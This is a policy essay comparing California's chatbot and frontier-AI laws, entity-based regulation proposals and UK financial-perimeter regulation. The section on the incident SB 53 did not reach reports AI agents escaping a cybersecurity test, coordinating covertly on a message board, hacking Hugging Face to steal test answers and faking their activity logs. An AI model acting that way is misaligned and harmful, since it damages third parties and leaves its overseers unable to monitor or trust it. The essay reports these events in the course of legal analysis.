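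The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever the company markets it for. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's commentary, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, provided they can recall a user's past conversations and meet social needs when prompted. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned that it might also cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants.

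The law has three exclusions. The broadest is for a bot that a company uses only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. ChatGPT can do all of these things, but it probably doesn't qualify because people also talk to it about their lives. The law also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

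If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly say that it is artificial. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging them to have sex.

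The crisis protocol does not cover threats to other people, so it would not have required OpenAI to act on the messages on the Tumbler Ridge account. An operator could also often avoid the duties towards minors by never asking users their age, and so not knowing which of them were minors.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation, but the law gives no agency the power to investigate or fine operators. From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and the office will publish the figures. A low number could mean that few users were in distress or that the operator's system missed them, although the law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

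California began replacing part of this law within nine months. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which keeps the definition of a companion chatbot but repeals the duties towards known minors. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A user's own statement of their age will probably not be enough. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027.

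An operator that allows children will have to assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off features such as long-term memory by default. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. An operator that excludes children will only have to check ages and publish how it does so.

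The new assessment covers harms from legal as well as illegal answers, whereas the UK's new power over standalone chatbots is limited to illegal ones. A California Assembly committee analysis of the bill lists severe psychological or emotional harm that is foreseeable "to a reasonable child". Advice on extreme dieting could qualify. The standard could work against a child who already has an eating disorder, because a company might argue that a reasonable child would have ignored the advice.

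### Whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes

SB 243 itself provides for enforcement only through private lawsuits, so its enforcement depends heavily on whether companies can use Section 230 as a defense. That federal statute overrides inconsistent state laws, but it protects companies only for information that someone else provided. It defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a sentence seems at least partly responsible for it.

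Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at the US Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. He suggested that an AI that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting and arranging other people's content, and so falls outside Section 230's protection. But the Court decided the case without ruling on that law, and remarks at a hearing are not binding.

The opposing argument is that a model's words derive from text other people wrote and from the user's prompt. This is most persuasive when a chatbot summarises a web page, the kind of use that EFF would protect. It is much less persuasive when a companion app tells a teenager her friends do not understand her, since no third party wrote that message. The courts have not settled the question.

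Even a broad reading of Section 230 would leave parts of SB 243 enforceable, because a lawsuit over a missing crisis protocol or break reminder concerns what the company itself failed to do. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because the claim concerned the product's design, not anything a user had published.

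Companies can also argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a boy's suicide. If higher courts accepted it, California's content duties would be more vulnerable than its disclosure and reporting duties.

### SB 53 and frontier developers

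SB 53 addresses much larger disasters. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task.

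A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, and has itself used or intends to use that much computing power. A firm that makes small changes to someone else's model therefore does not qualify. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

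Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger to the authorities.

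A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its models against theft and decides whether to release them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risk from using its models internally, by default every three months.

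Under this law, the company largely writes its own rules, and breaking them is an offence against the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

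Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only against large frontier developers. Penalties are limited to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same model. According to CSIS, its final text adopted SB 53's thresholds, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and has no whistleblower protections. Illinois has since passed a similar law that also requires outside evaluations. California only requires companies to disclose such evaluations if they use them.

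### The incident that SB 53 did not reach

SB 53 faced its first major challenge in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face in an attempt to steal the test's answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board used for secret communication between agents, and that 700 joined the attack. On 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law.

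The definition of a critical safety incident makes this plausible. Three of its four parts require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the hacking of a company met none of these conditions. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if it does so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

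The officials' conclusion is open to question here. The research group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This happened during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. It is harder to decide whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a company deciding whether to report has a strong incentive to conclude that it did not.

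California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 when it was a bill, has asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The first public summaries of incident reports are not due until January 2027.

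Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered the hack. SB 1047's main safety duties also concerned mass casualties and very large losses, so it might not have prevented the attack, but it would have required yearly independent audits. After the hack, OpenAI voluntarily let in outside investigators but limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal mandate would have been in a stronger position to refuse those terms.

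### Companies that each law misses

SB 53 covers some developers that laws on platforms and chatbots do not. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting others use, modify or copy it, which fits publishing a model's weights. It also covers models that large developers use only internally. But few companies meet the thresholds. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to CSIS, which concluded that in practice the law covered xAI and OpenAI. These are outside estimates, and developers rarely publish the true figures.

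Because of SB 53's revenue threshold, a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells almost nothing could also train a frontier model without having to write a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a related worry about a "regulatory cliff", where companies might stay just below the computing threshold or arrange their operations to stay under the revenue threshold. SB 53 makes the second tactic harder by counting affiliates' revenue.

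If a small firm builds a companion app on a large developer's model, SB 243 places duties on the small firm. The developer has duties under SB 243 only if it offers its own companion chatbot to Californians. SB 53 may cover the developer, but one teenager's death is far below that law's threshold for a catastrophe. Neither law requires the developer to make its model safer for children who use other firms' apps.

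Neither law covers a small developer that publishes the weights of a capable model trained with less computing power. They also do not cover a standalone image generator that makes sexual pictures of real people, because it does not converse with users and the harm is not catastrophic.

### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their argument for entity-based rules in July 2025, about three months before SB 53 became law. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale, and Ball has since worked at the White House and now works at OpenAI. Their argument covers only risks from the most advanced systems, such as help with biological weapons or models that deceive their developers. They argue that legal duties addressing these risks should depend more on a company's characteristics than on a model's properties or how people use it.

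One objection to rules based on models is that computing power is a poor and unstable measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and improves when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used too little computing power for SB 1047 to have covered it. Hundreds of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model.

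Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may train a model on text that another model generated, restart a failed training run, or keep training a model after release, and a legislature would have to decide whether each of these counts. Two states could decide differently, so the same model could be covered in one and not the other. Companies could also adjust their methods to stay just under the threshold.

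Lawmakers could instead regulate models that show dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers do not agree on how to measure these abilities, and that such a rule would discourage developers from looking for them. Some dangers do not come from a model's properties. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

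They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Financial regulators often supervise the whole firm for this reason. Drugs are different because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later. Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators could choose a different figure, or count only spending on computing power.

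Scoping the law by company would cover internal use directly. A company would come under the law before it released anything, and might have to report regularly on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model became a new one. Training methods that needed less computing power would not affect coverage as long as the company's total spending stayed above the threshold, so OpenAI would have been covered whatever it spent on o1-mini.

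SB 53 is only partly entity-based. It applies only to companies that train frontier models, and their frameworks and incident reports cover only those models. If a large developer's most dangerous system were a small model like o1-mini, most of the law's duties would not extend to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a mixed design, in which a computing-power threshold triggers duties covering the whole company, as a possible step towards their entity-based approach.

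### Replies to Ball and Ramakrishnan

Supporters of use-based rules can point to SB 243. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of the problems with such rules is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill on discrimination by AI systems. They argue that a small business might have had to write an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. But SB 243 imposes a few specific duties for one kind of product, while HB 1709 covered decisions throughout the economy. The business that offers a companion chatbot controls how the chatbot presents itself to a lonely teenager, so it makes sense for the law to regulate that business.

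The two positions are compatible, since Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses of AI may need their own rules. Their argument is strongest for dangers that arise during training, which a business renting the model can't detect. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops, drew the same distinction. They supported rules for the most advanced systems but warned that these would address only a small fraction of AI's problems, because harms such as discrimination and disinformation mostly come from other systems.

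A more serious objection concerns small companies with capable models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those it covered. R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was a partial example in January 2025. It reportedly cost about $6 million to train, but DeepSeek's total spending seems to have been much higher, so a threshold based on the company's yearly spending might have covered DeepSeek where one based on the model's cost did not.

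A test based on spending would miss a company that cheaply adapted a model someone else had published. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, their approach would be necessary but not sufficient, and that they have no very good answer for the models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, since strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature acknowledges that smaller developers' models may need further legislation. An earlier draft would have had the Attorney General propose to the Legislature a way to manage this risk, but the final law left that out.

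The weakening link between training compute and capability counts against a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but spending is a proxy for capability too. If companies find much cheaper ways to train powerful models, a firm could reach the frontier on well under $1 billion a year. A legislature would also have to define which spending counts, much as it has to define which computation counts, including whether to count chips that a company buys for research and then uses mostly to serve customers.

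Computing power is hard to abandon as a threshold. Toner and Fist note that it is relatively easy to define and measure, and that a rule aimed at the models that use the most computing power would automatically exempt small developers. But they thought a compute threshold would probably not be enough in the long run, and suggested combining it with others, such as test performance or number of users. Spending may be a better main threshold for the largest companies because it changes less with each new training method, but a law that relied on spending alone would need a way to cover a small firm whose model proved dangerous.

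The word "frontier" has no settled legal meaning either. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. A fixed threshold that describes the cutting edge when it is set ends up covering models far behind it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares five definitions from three measures, including two from successive versions of SB 1047. That bill's final text combined 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a training cost of $100 million, whereas SB 53 dropped the cost and added the developer's revenue. A Michigan bill uses a developer's spending on computing power instead of a number of operations.

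California's procedure for keeping its definitions current is weak, because recommended changes have no effect until the Legislature passes another bill. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the department must send the Legislature recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. An earlier version of the law would have let the Attorney General update the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

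## How the United Kingdom draws the line around financial services

Unlike California's AI law, British financial regulation usually lets ministers change whom the rules cover without a new statute. The Treasury does this by issuing an order that amends a list of activities that dates from 2001. Anyone doing a listed activity needs permission first. Ministers have brought funeral plans, claims management companies and cryptoassets under supervision this way, often years after the first warnings. The system's worst failure involved a company that had permission for minor activities and used it to sell risky bonds to more than 11,000 people.

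### A ban, a list and exceptions

The "general prohibition" in section 19 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom, or claiming to, unless they are authorised or exempt. Under the Act, the Treasury lists these activities and the investments they relate to in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001*. Charging for advice on which shares to buy requires authorisation, but charging for advice on which vintage wine to buy does not, because wine is not on the list of investments.

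The FCA's guidance for firms, *PERG 2 Authorisation and regulated activities*, presents the law as a series of questions. Suppose a furniture company advertises that it will look after people's savings, pay 5% interest and return the money on request. It spends the money on inventory.

The company must first ask whether it is acting by way of business. The Treasury has set a special test for deposits, which excludes anyone who takes them only on particular occasions and does not claim to take them day to day. A woman who borrows from three friends to open a café is therefore outside the rules. The furniture company advertises all year, so it is acting by way of business.

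The activity must also be on the list. Accepting deposits is a listed activity if the recipient lends the money to others or uses it to finance any other activity to a material extent. The furniture company buys stock with the money, so it is accepting deposits, even though most people would not call it a bank. Finally, the company must be acting in the United Kingdom, which is easy to establish for a shop in Leeds but harder for a firm whose managers, clients and assets are in different countries.

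The Order excludes some payments from the definition of a deposit, such as money from a close relative or money a company receives for its own bonds. Some bodies, including local authorities, can accept deposits without authorisation. The furniture company fits none of these exceptions, so it must apply for authorisation to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Most other financial firms apply to the FCA. If the company instead sold three-year bonds at the same 5%, it would not be accepting deposits, though its customers might see little difference.

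Breaching the general prohibition is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison and an unlimited fine. A defendant can escape conviction by showing that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. An unauthorised firm's agreements may also be unenforceable, so a lender's borrowers might not have to repay. An authorised firm's agreement can also be unenforceable if the firm made it because of something an unauthorised intermediary did.

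Whether permission is needed depends on the activity, but the regulator gives that permission to a firm, and many authorised firms also do unregulated business. The FCA has some powers over this other business, though they are weaker than its powers over regulated activities. For example, it can investigate and withdraw a firm's permissions because of what it finds.

### Keeping the list up to date

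The FCA has to persuade the Treasury to add to the list of regulated activities, as the Treasury did in February 2026 with an order creating seven for cryptoassets. The FCA exerts influence mainly through its perimeter report, which its chief executive discusses once a year with a Treasury minister. The Treasury published the record of their fifth meeting, held in April 2026, about three months later.

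The FCA's March 2026 report has 29 entries. In 15 of them, the FCA wants the law to change. The other 14 mostly explain the limits of its powers, since consumers often assume they have protection when they do not. Each entry gives the date the issue was first raised in public, which makes the delays easy to see. For cryptoassets, that date is June 2019, more than six years before the Treasury's order.

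Some requests to extend the perimeter fail altogether. Investment consultants do not need authorisation to advise pension funds and other large investors on where to put their money. In 2018 the competition authority recommended bringing them under FCA regulation. The government announced in May 2025 that it no longer intended to legislate, because other bills had priority. The FCA still wants the change, and its chief executive raised it again at the April meeting.

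In 2019 a parliamentary committee tried to give these requests more force by recommending that the FCA have a formal power to propose changes to the perimeter. The government refused, arguing that it already monitored the perimeter and spoke regularly to regulators. The committee repeated the recommendation in 2021 and added that the Treasury should consider each proposal promptly and publish its response.

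The government is right that some gaps are deliberate. Loans to limited companies, for example, are outside the perimeter because successive governments have wanted most commercial lending to stay unregulated. Elected politicians should make such choices, and a regulator tends to see the harm in its own field more clearly than the drawbacks of preventing it. But a published response to each proposal would still leave the choice with ministers, and would show whether they had made one or had simply not dealt with the proposal.

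The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Treasury a lighter option, the designated activities regime. The Treasury can designate an activity by regulations, and the FCA can then write rules for anyone who does it, without having to authorise them first. Despite the name, the Treasury designates the activity and not particular firms. (A different power covers critical suppliers to financial firms, such as cloud companies.)

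Short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply, suits this approach. A hedge fund and a private individual can both do it, and the market needs the same disclosures from either. Making every short seller apply for authorisation would add little. The disadvantage is that the FCA does not vet people in advance and may not know who they are until something goes wrong.

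### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold mini-bonds, which typically offer high returns in exchange for high risk. It advertised interest of up to 8% a year and said it lent the money to small businesses. By the time it collapsed in January 2019, 11,625 investors had bought bonds worth £237 million, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021). That is an average of about £20,400 each. The administrators first estimated that investors might recover as little as 20% of their money. In December 2020 a minister put the figure at 25%, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 17th December 2020* (2020).

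LCF was an authorised firm, but issuing bonds was not a regulated activity. The FCA began regulating LCF in April 2014, when it took over about 50,000 consumer credit firms from another regulator. In 2016 it gave LCF permission to act as a credit broker alongside its main, unregulated business, and in June 2017 it added permission for corporate finance work. LCF hardly used either permission. The former appeal judge Dame Elizabeth Gloster (2020) found in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation* that LCF had told the FCA in a business plan that it had no revenue from regulated business in 2015 and 2016.

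The FCA's rules did cover the bonds' advertisements, which its staff objected to six times between January 2016 and August 2017. They first objected to the phrase "Protection 100%". LCF changed it to "Assets secured" and added a risk warning, and the FCA closed the file. Staff treated each objection separately, and none led to a detailed review of the company.

Members of the public also warned the FCA. One person rang at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018. The FCA's written policies did not make clear whether call handlers should pass on allegations about an authorised firm's unregulated business, and handlers often did not. Some reassured callers that the bonds were reputable because the FCA had authorised LCF. A supervisor who did receive one allegation noted that it concerned unregulated activities and recorded it as "within risk tolerance".

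Authorisation helped LCF to sell its bonds. Many bondholders told Gloster that they would not have invested if the company had not been authorised. She wrote that authorisation gave LCF an unjustified "imprimatur of respectability", which the Treasury Committee calls the "halo effect". The FCA's public register added to the problem, because it was hard to understand and did not warn that authorised firms could sell unregulated products.

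LCF also benefited from a gap between two authorities. In November 2017 it obtained approval to manage ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, and its sales rose significantly. The bonds did not meet the legal requirements for an ISA, but neither the FCA nor the tax authority was responsible for checking. By September 2018 LCF was taking in £10 million to £15 million a month. The FCA visited its offices unannounced that December.

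Gloster blamed the FCA's policing of the perimeter more than where Parliament had drawn it. The FCA could examine all of LCF's business and withdraw its permissions, but staff habitually ignored whatever was outside the perimeter, and one described allegations of fraud as "principally a matter for the police". Andrew Bailey, who became the FCA's chief executive in July 2016, told MPs that the influx of credit firms had overwhelmed its capacity to supervise small companies. He also disputed that a few focused changes would have fixed the problem. Gloster accepted that the FCA had limited resources but did not think this excused ignoring so many warnings. Her argument is stronger on LCF itself, because passing on a telephone call takes few resources.

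The public paid for much of the loss. Britain's compensation scheme for customers of failed financial firms generally covers only regulated activities, so it could help only some of LCF's investors, such as those who had received misleading advice. It had paid out just over £50.9 million by December 2020. Parliament then passed an Act in October 2021 to compensate others, although the state had chosen not to regulate the product they had bought. The Complaints Commissioner (2022), who reviews complaints against the FCA, explains that the government offered them 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000.

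The FCA has since started a "use it or lose it" programme to remove permissions that firms do not use. Its new Firm Checker lets consumers see whether a firm has permission for the particular service it is offering, not just whether it is on the register. The Treasury has also used the designated activities regime for public offers of securities, including mini-bonds. Since January 2026, companies raising more than £5 million from the public this way have generally had to use an authorised platform.

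### Buy now, pay later

Consumer lending was already on the Treasury's list when buy now, pay later companies arrived, but an exemption covered their product. *Woolard Review* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, identifies it as article 60F(2) of the Order, which covered interest-free loans for a particular purchase, repayable within a year in no more than 12 instalments. Companies offered credit on these terms, and lending under the exemption grew from £60 million in 2017 to more than £13 billion in 2024, according to the FCA's *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026).

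In September 2020 the FCA's board asked Christopher Woolard, its former interim chief executive, to review the market for unsecured credit, including products outside the perimeter. He thought the matter urgent enough to write to the Treasury before he had finished (*Letter from Chris Woolard to Economic Secretary*, 2021). *A review of change and innovation in the Unsecured Credit Market* (Woolard, 2021), published on 2 February, recommended bringing buy now, pay later under FCA regulation. The FCA's board agreed that there was a "strong and pressing case" for this, and its chair also wrote to the Treasury.

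The Treasury made the necessary order on 14 July 2025, and it took effect a year later. Identifying the gap and recommending a remedy took about four months, and closing it took almost five and a half years. Ministers had intended to regulate businesses that arranged this credit while selling in people's homes, but in June 2025 they decided to exempt all shops and other sellers that only arrange it.

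Existing lenders could keep lending while they applied for authorisation. Payment Expert (2026) reports that, under a temporary scheme, those offering the product on 15 July 2025 could register between 15 May and 1 July 2026. They then had six months from the start of regulation to apply for full authorisation. By August the FCA listed 15 lenders with temporary permission, including Clearpay, several credit unions and Access Fertility. They had to follow the new rules from the first day of regulation. Loans made before that day remain unregulated.

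The buy now, pay later rules have been in force for less than five months, too short a time to tell whether fewer people are missing payments. The FCA intends to judge the results from its consumer surveys, lenders' returns and complaints. It found that users of this credit were more likely than the general population to be in financial difficulty, and it expects the affordability checks to reduce borrowing at first. Some shoppers will lose a useful, interest-free way to spread the cost of a purchase.

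### A list of activities for AI

To copy this method, legislators would need to name risky activities before the harm occurs. They can do this for some uses of AI, such as offering a companion chatbot to children or running a website that distributes models. California and Australia already regulate these activities much as the Treasury's Order regulates accepting deposits. In each case the regulator can identify the company responsible and has a reasonable idea of what could go wrong.

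The FCA has already encountered the difficulty that a general-purpose model has no single activity. Its March 2026 report includes an entry on people who ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with their finances. A chatbot that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice is probably inside the perimeter, but someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question about their pension is not receiving regulated advice and cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA has not asked for this to change and is concentrating on making sure consumers understand the difference. At the April meeting the minister agreed that the Treasury and the FCA should work together to understand how AI affects the perimeter.

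Charles Randell, a former chair of the FCA, told the Treasury Committee that similar activities should be regulated in the same way. On that principle, both chatbots should be inside the regulatory perimeter. But a general-purpose chatbot also answers medical and legal questions, writes software and keeps people company, and its users choose which of these it does. If every regulator brought chatbots inside its own perimeter, the company might need dozens of permissions for activities it never set out to offer.

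Legislators could instead add the training of large models to the list, using a computing threshold like the EU's. Regulators would have difficulty judging the applications. They know from long experience what can go wrong with deposits, for instance that a bank may lend them out and be unable to repay them. They have no comparable knowledge of a model that does not exist yet, so they would be less sure what to require of an applicant.

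Waiting for permission could also delay model releases. LCF's first application took more than seven months, from October 2015 to June 2016, and leading AI companies often release new models at shorter intervals. A regulator could reduce the delay by authorising the developer rather than each model, just as the FCA authorises firms. The scheme would then resemble the entity-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, using an activity only to identify which companies it covers.

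Another part of the general prohibition, the requirement to act "by way of business", would transfer badly to AI developers. It generally leaves out a burial society that provides funeral plans to its own members without profit. That exclusion makes sense for funeral plans, but people can misuse a model's weights whether a company sold them or a university gave them away.

The prohibition also applies only to activities carried on in the United Kingdom. Even within finance, the FCA generally cannot see overseas firms that use an exclusion to serve British customers from abroad. Most leading AI developers train their models in the United States or China. Australia's online safety law avoids the problem because its scope depends on where the user is.

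Making agreements unenforceable is a strong deterrent in finance because a lender that cannot collect its loans loses its capital. Cancelling a chatbot user's contract would cost the company little, since the user may have paid nothing or a few pounds a month, and it would not undo the harm. An AI law would have to rely more on fines, or on orders to change or withdraw a product.

Financial advertising rules do not apply to some promotions aimed at wealthy or experienced investors. The FCA finds that consumers often certify themselves as wealthy or experienced when they do not qualify, and it wants firms to verify investors' status instead. Companion apps that rely on users to state their own age have the same weakness.

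One arrangement in finance might help with small companies that build on a large developer's model. An "appointed representative" can carry on regulated business without its own authorisation if an authorised firm, its principal, takes responsibility for it. Similarly, a developer could be made responsible for the companion apps built on its model. But the FCA has limited power to judge whether a firm is fit to be a principal, and some customers of representatives cannot take complaints to the ombudsman. In February 2026 the Treasury consulted on requiring new principals to obtain a specific permission. An AI developer with thousands of business customers would find it even harder than financial principals do to supervise them all, and it could not supervise people who had downloaded its weights.

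### A register and a duty to report gaps

With a register of AI developers, a supervisor would know which companies existed and what they were training, including models the public had not used. The register could also create another halo effect, because a developer that had registered one model might advertise the fact when selling a companion app that nobody had examined.

Registration is most likely to mislead people when it involves few checks. Some lenders, safe custody providers and other firms already register with the FCA only so that it can enforce anti-money-laundering rules. The FCA's conduct rules do not apply to them, and authorised firms that deal with them have to make their own checks. An AI register would probably start with little more than names, models and contact details. To avoid misleading people, it would have to show what the regulator had and had not examined for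 each product.

Reporting on gaps would be the easiest part to copy, because a regulator can describe a gap before anyone agrees on how to close it. But the regulator has to be in a position to notice the gap, as the FCA was with buy now, pay later because it already supervised other consumer lenders. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the FCA have no clear reason to investigate a company that only trains models, so a duty to report gaps would have to specify which regulator was responsible for such companies.

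Ministers would also need a deadline for responding. The FCA publicly warned about buy now, pay later, and its board agreed, but the rules took more than five years to take effect, longer than the four years ChatGPT has been available.

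## Regulatory arbitrage: what banking studies measured and what is known about AI firms

When a government extends a regulatory perimeter, as the Treasury did for buy now, pay later, it also creates a new boundary that companies can try to stay outside. Economists have studied this in banking, where regulators' detailed records of who lends to whom let them estimate how much business moved because of a rule, and sometimes who bore the risk afterwards. There are a few clear cases of AI companies withdrawing from strict jurisdictions, and many more ways in which a company could avoid a rule.

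### Goodhart's boundary problem

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the boundary problem its name. His paper *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) argues that any regulation with a real effect penalises firms inside the perimeter relative to those just outside, so business moves outside. An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a set of reform proposals written during the financial crisis, explains the argument step by step.

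If regulators make banks hold more capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), the banks earn less on each loan or charge borrowers more. Some borrowers then turn to lenders the rules don't cover, and investors follow for the higher returns. The banks may also set up associated companies outside the perimeter to keep the business. The appendix suggests that a rule may be ineffective if regulated firms are not trying to avoid it.

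Business usually leaves regulated firms in good times, when people are optimistic and the rules seem an unnecessary cost. In a crisis it rushes back, as people move their money from unprotected firms to protected ones, and the unprotected firms have to sell assets cheaply to repay them. Britain had a small version of this in the 1970s. "Fringe banks" outside the main controls did much of the lending on property, and they collapsed with the property market in autumn 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 extended supervision to all banks.

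Regulating every financial institution, or none, would remove the boundary, but the appendix considers neither feasible. It recommends putting the boundary where few customers are likely to cross it. It would also let a large hedge fund choose between shrinking and accepting supervision, reasoning that a small fund can fail without much damage. However, firms cluster just below a size limit.

As in banking, strict rules could push chatbot users and developers towards less regulated services, but a rush back to regulated ones in a crisis is unlikely. Depositors run to regulated banks because the government insures their money there, and a regulated chatbot offers nothing comparable. Goodhart's advice on where to draw the regulatory line is also hard to follow for chatbots, since a teenager can switch from one companion app to another in a few minutes.

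### Conduits that left the risk with the banks

Before the 2008 crisis, large banks kept many of their long-term assets in separate companies called conduits. A conduit bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off, including mortgages and mortgage-backed securities. It paid for these assets by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. In July 2007, $1.3 trillion of this paper was outstanding, more than the value of outstanding US Treasury bills.

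Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, examined why banks set up conduits and who lost money when the market failed. Outside investors bought the conduits' commercial paper because a bank, usually the one that ran the conduit, had guaranteed it. A bank that gave a credit guarantee needed as much capital as if it held the assets itself. A liquidity guarantee was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of buyers for the commercial paper, and from 2004 US regulators required a tenth as much capital for it. If a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of loans on its own books, it needed only $800,000 for the same loans in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee.

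A liquidity guarantee was supposed to lapse if the conduit's assets defaulted, but banks defined default by measures that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The conduit's commercial paper fell due within weeks, so investors could almost always get their money back before the assets counted as in default. The guarantee therefore covered the risk of bad loans, although the capital rules assumed it did not.

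A bank might want a conduit for other reasons, such as providing finance to its customers. To isolate the effect of the capital rules, Acharya and colleagues compared guarantees that saved capital with those that did not, at US and European commercial banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Banks with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, which saved capital, even after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between banks. They found no such pattern for other paper. If weaker banks had just liked conduits more, they should have issued more of both kinds.

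The timing and geography are also consistent with regulatory arbitrage. The market stopped growing in 2001, when regulators considered raising the capital charge after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles. Growth resumed after regulators decided in 2004 against a large increase. Spain and Portugal did not allow guarantees with low capital charges, and banks based there did not run conduits.

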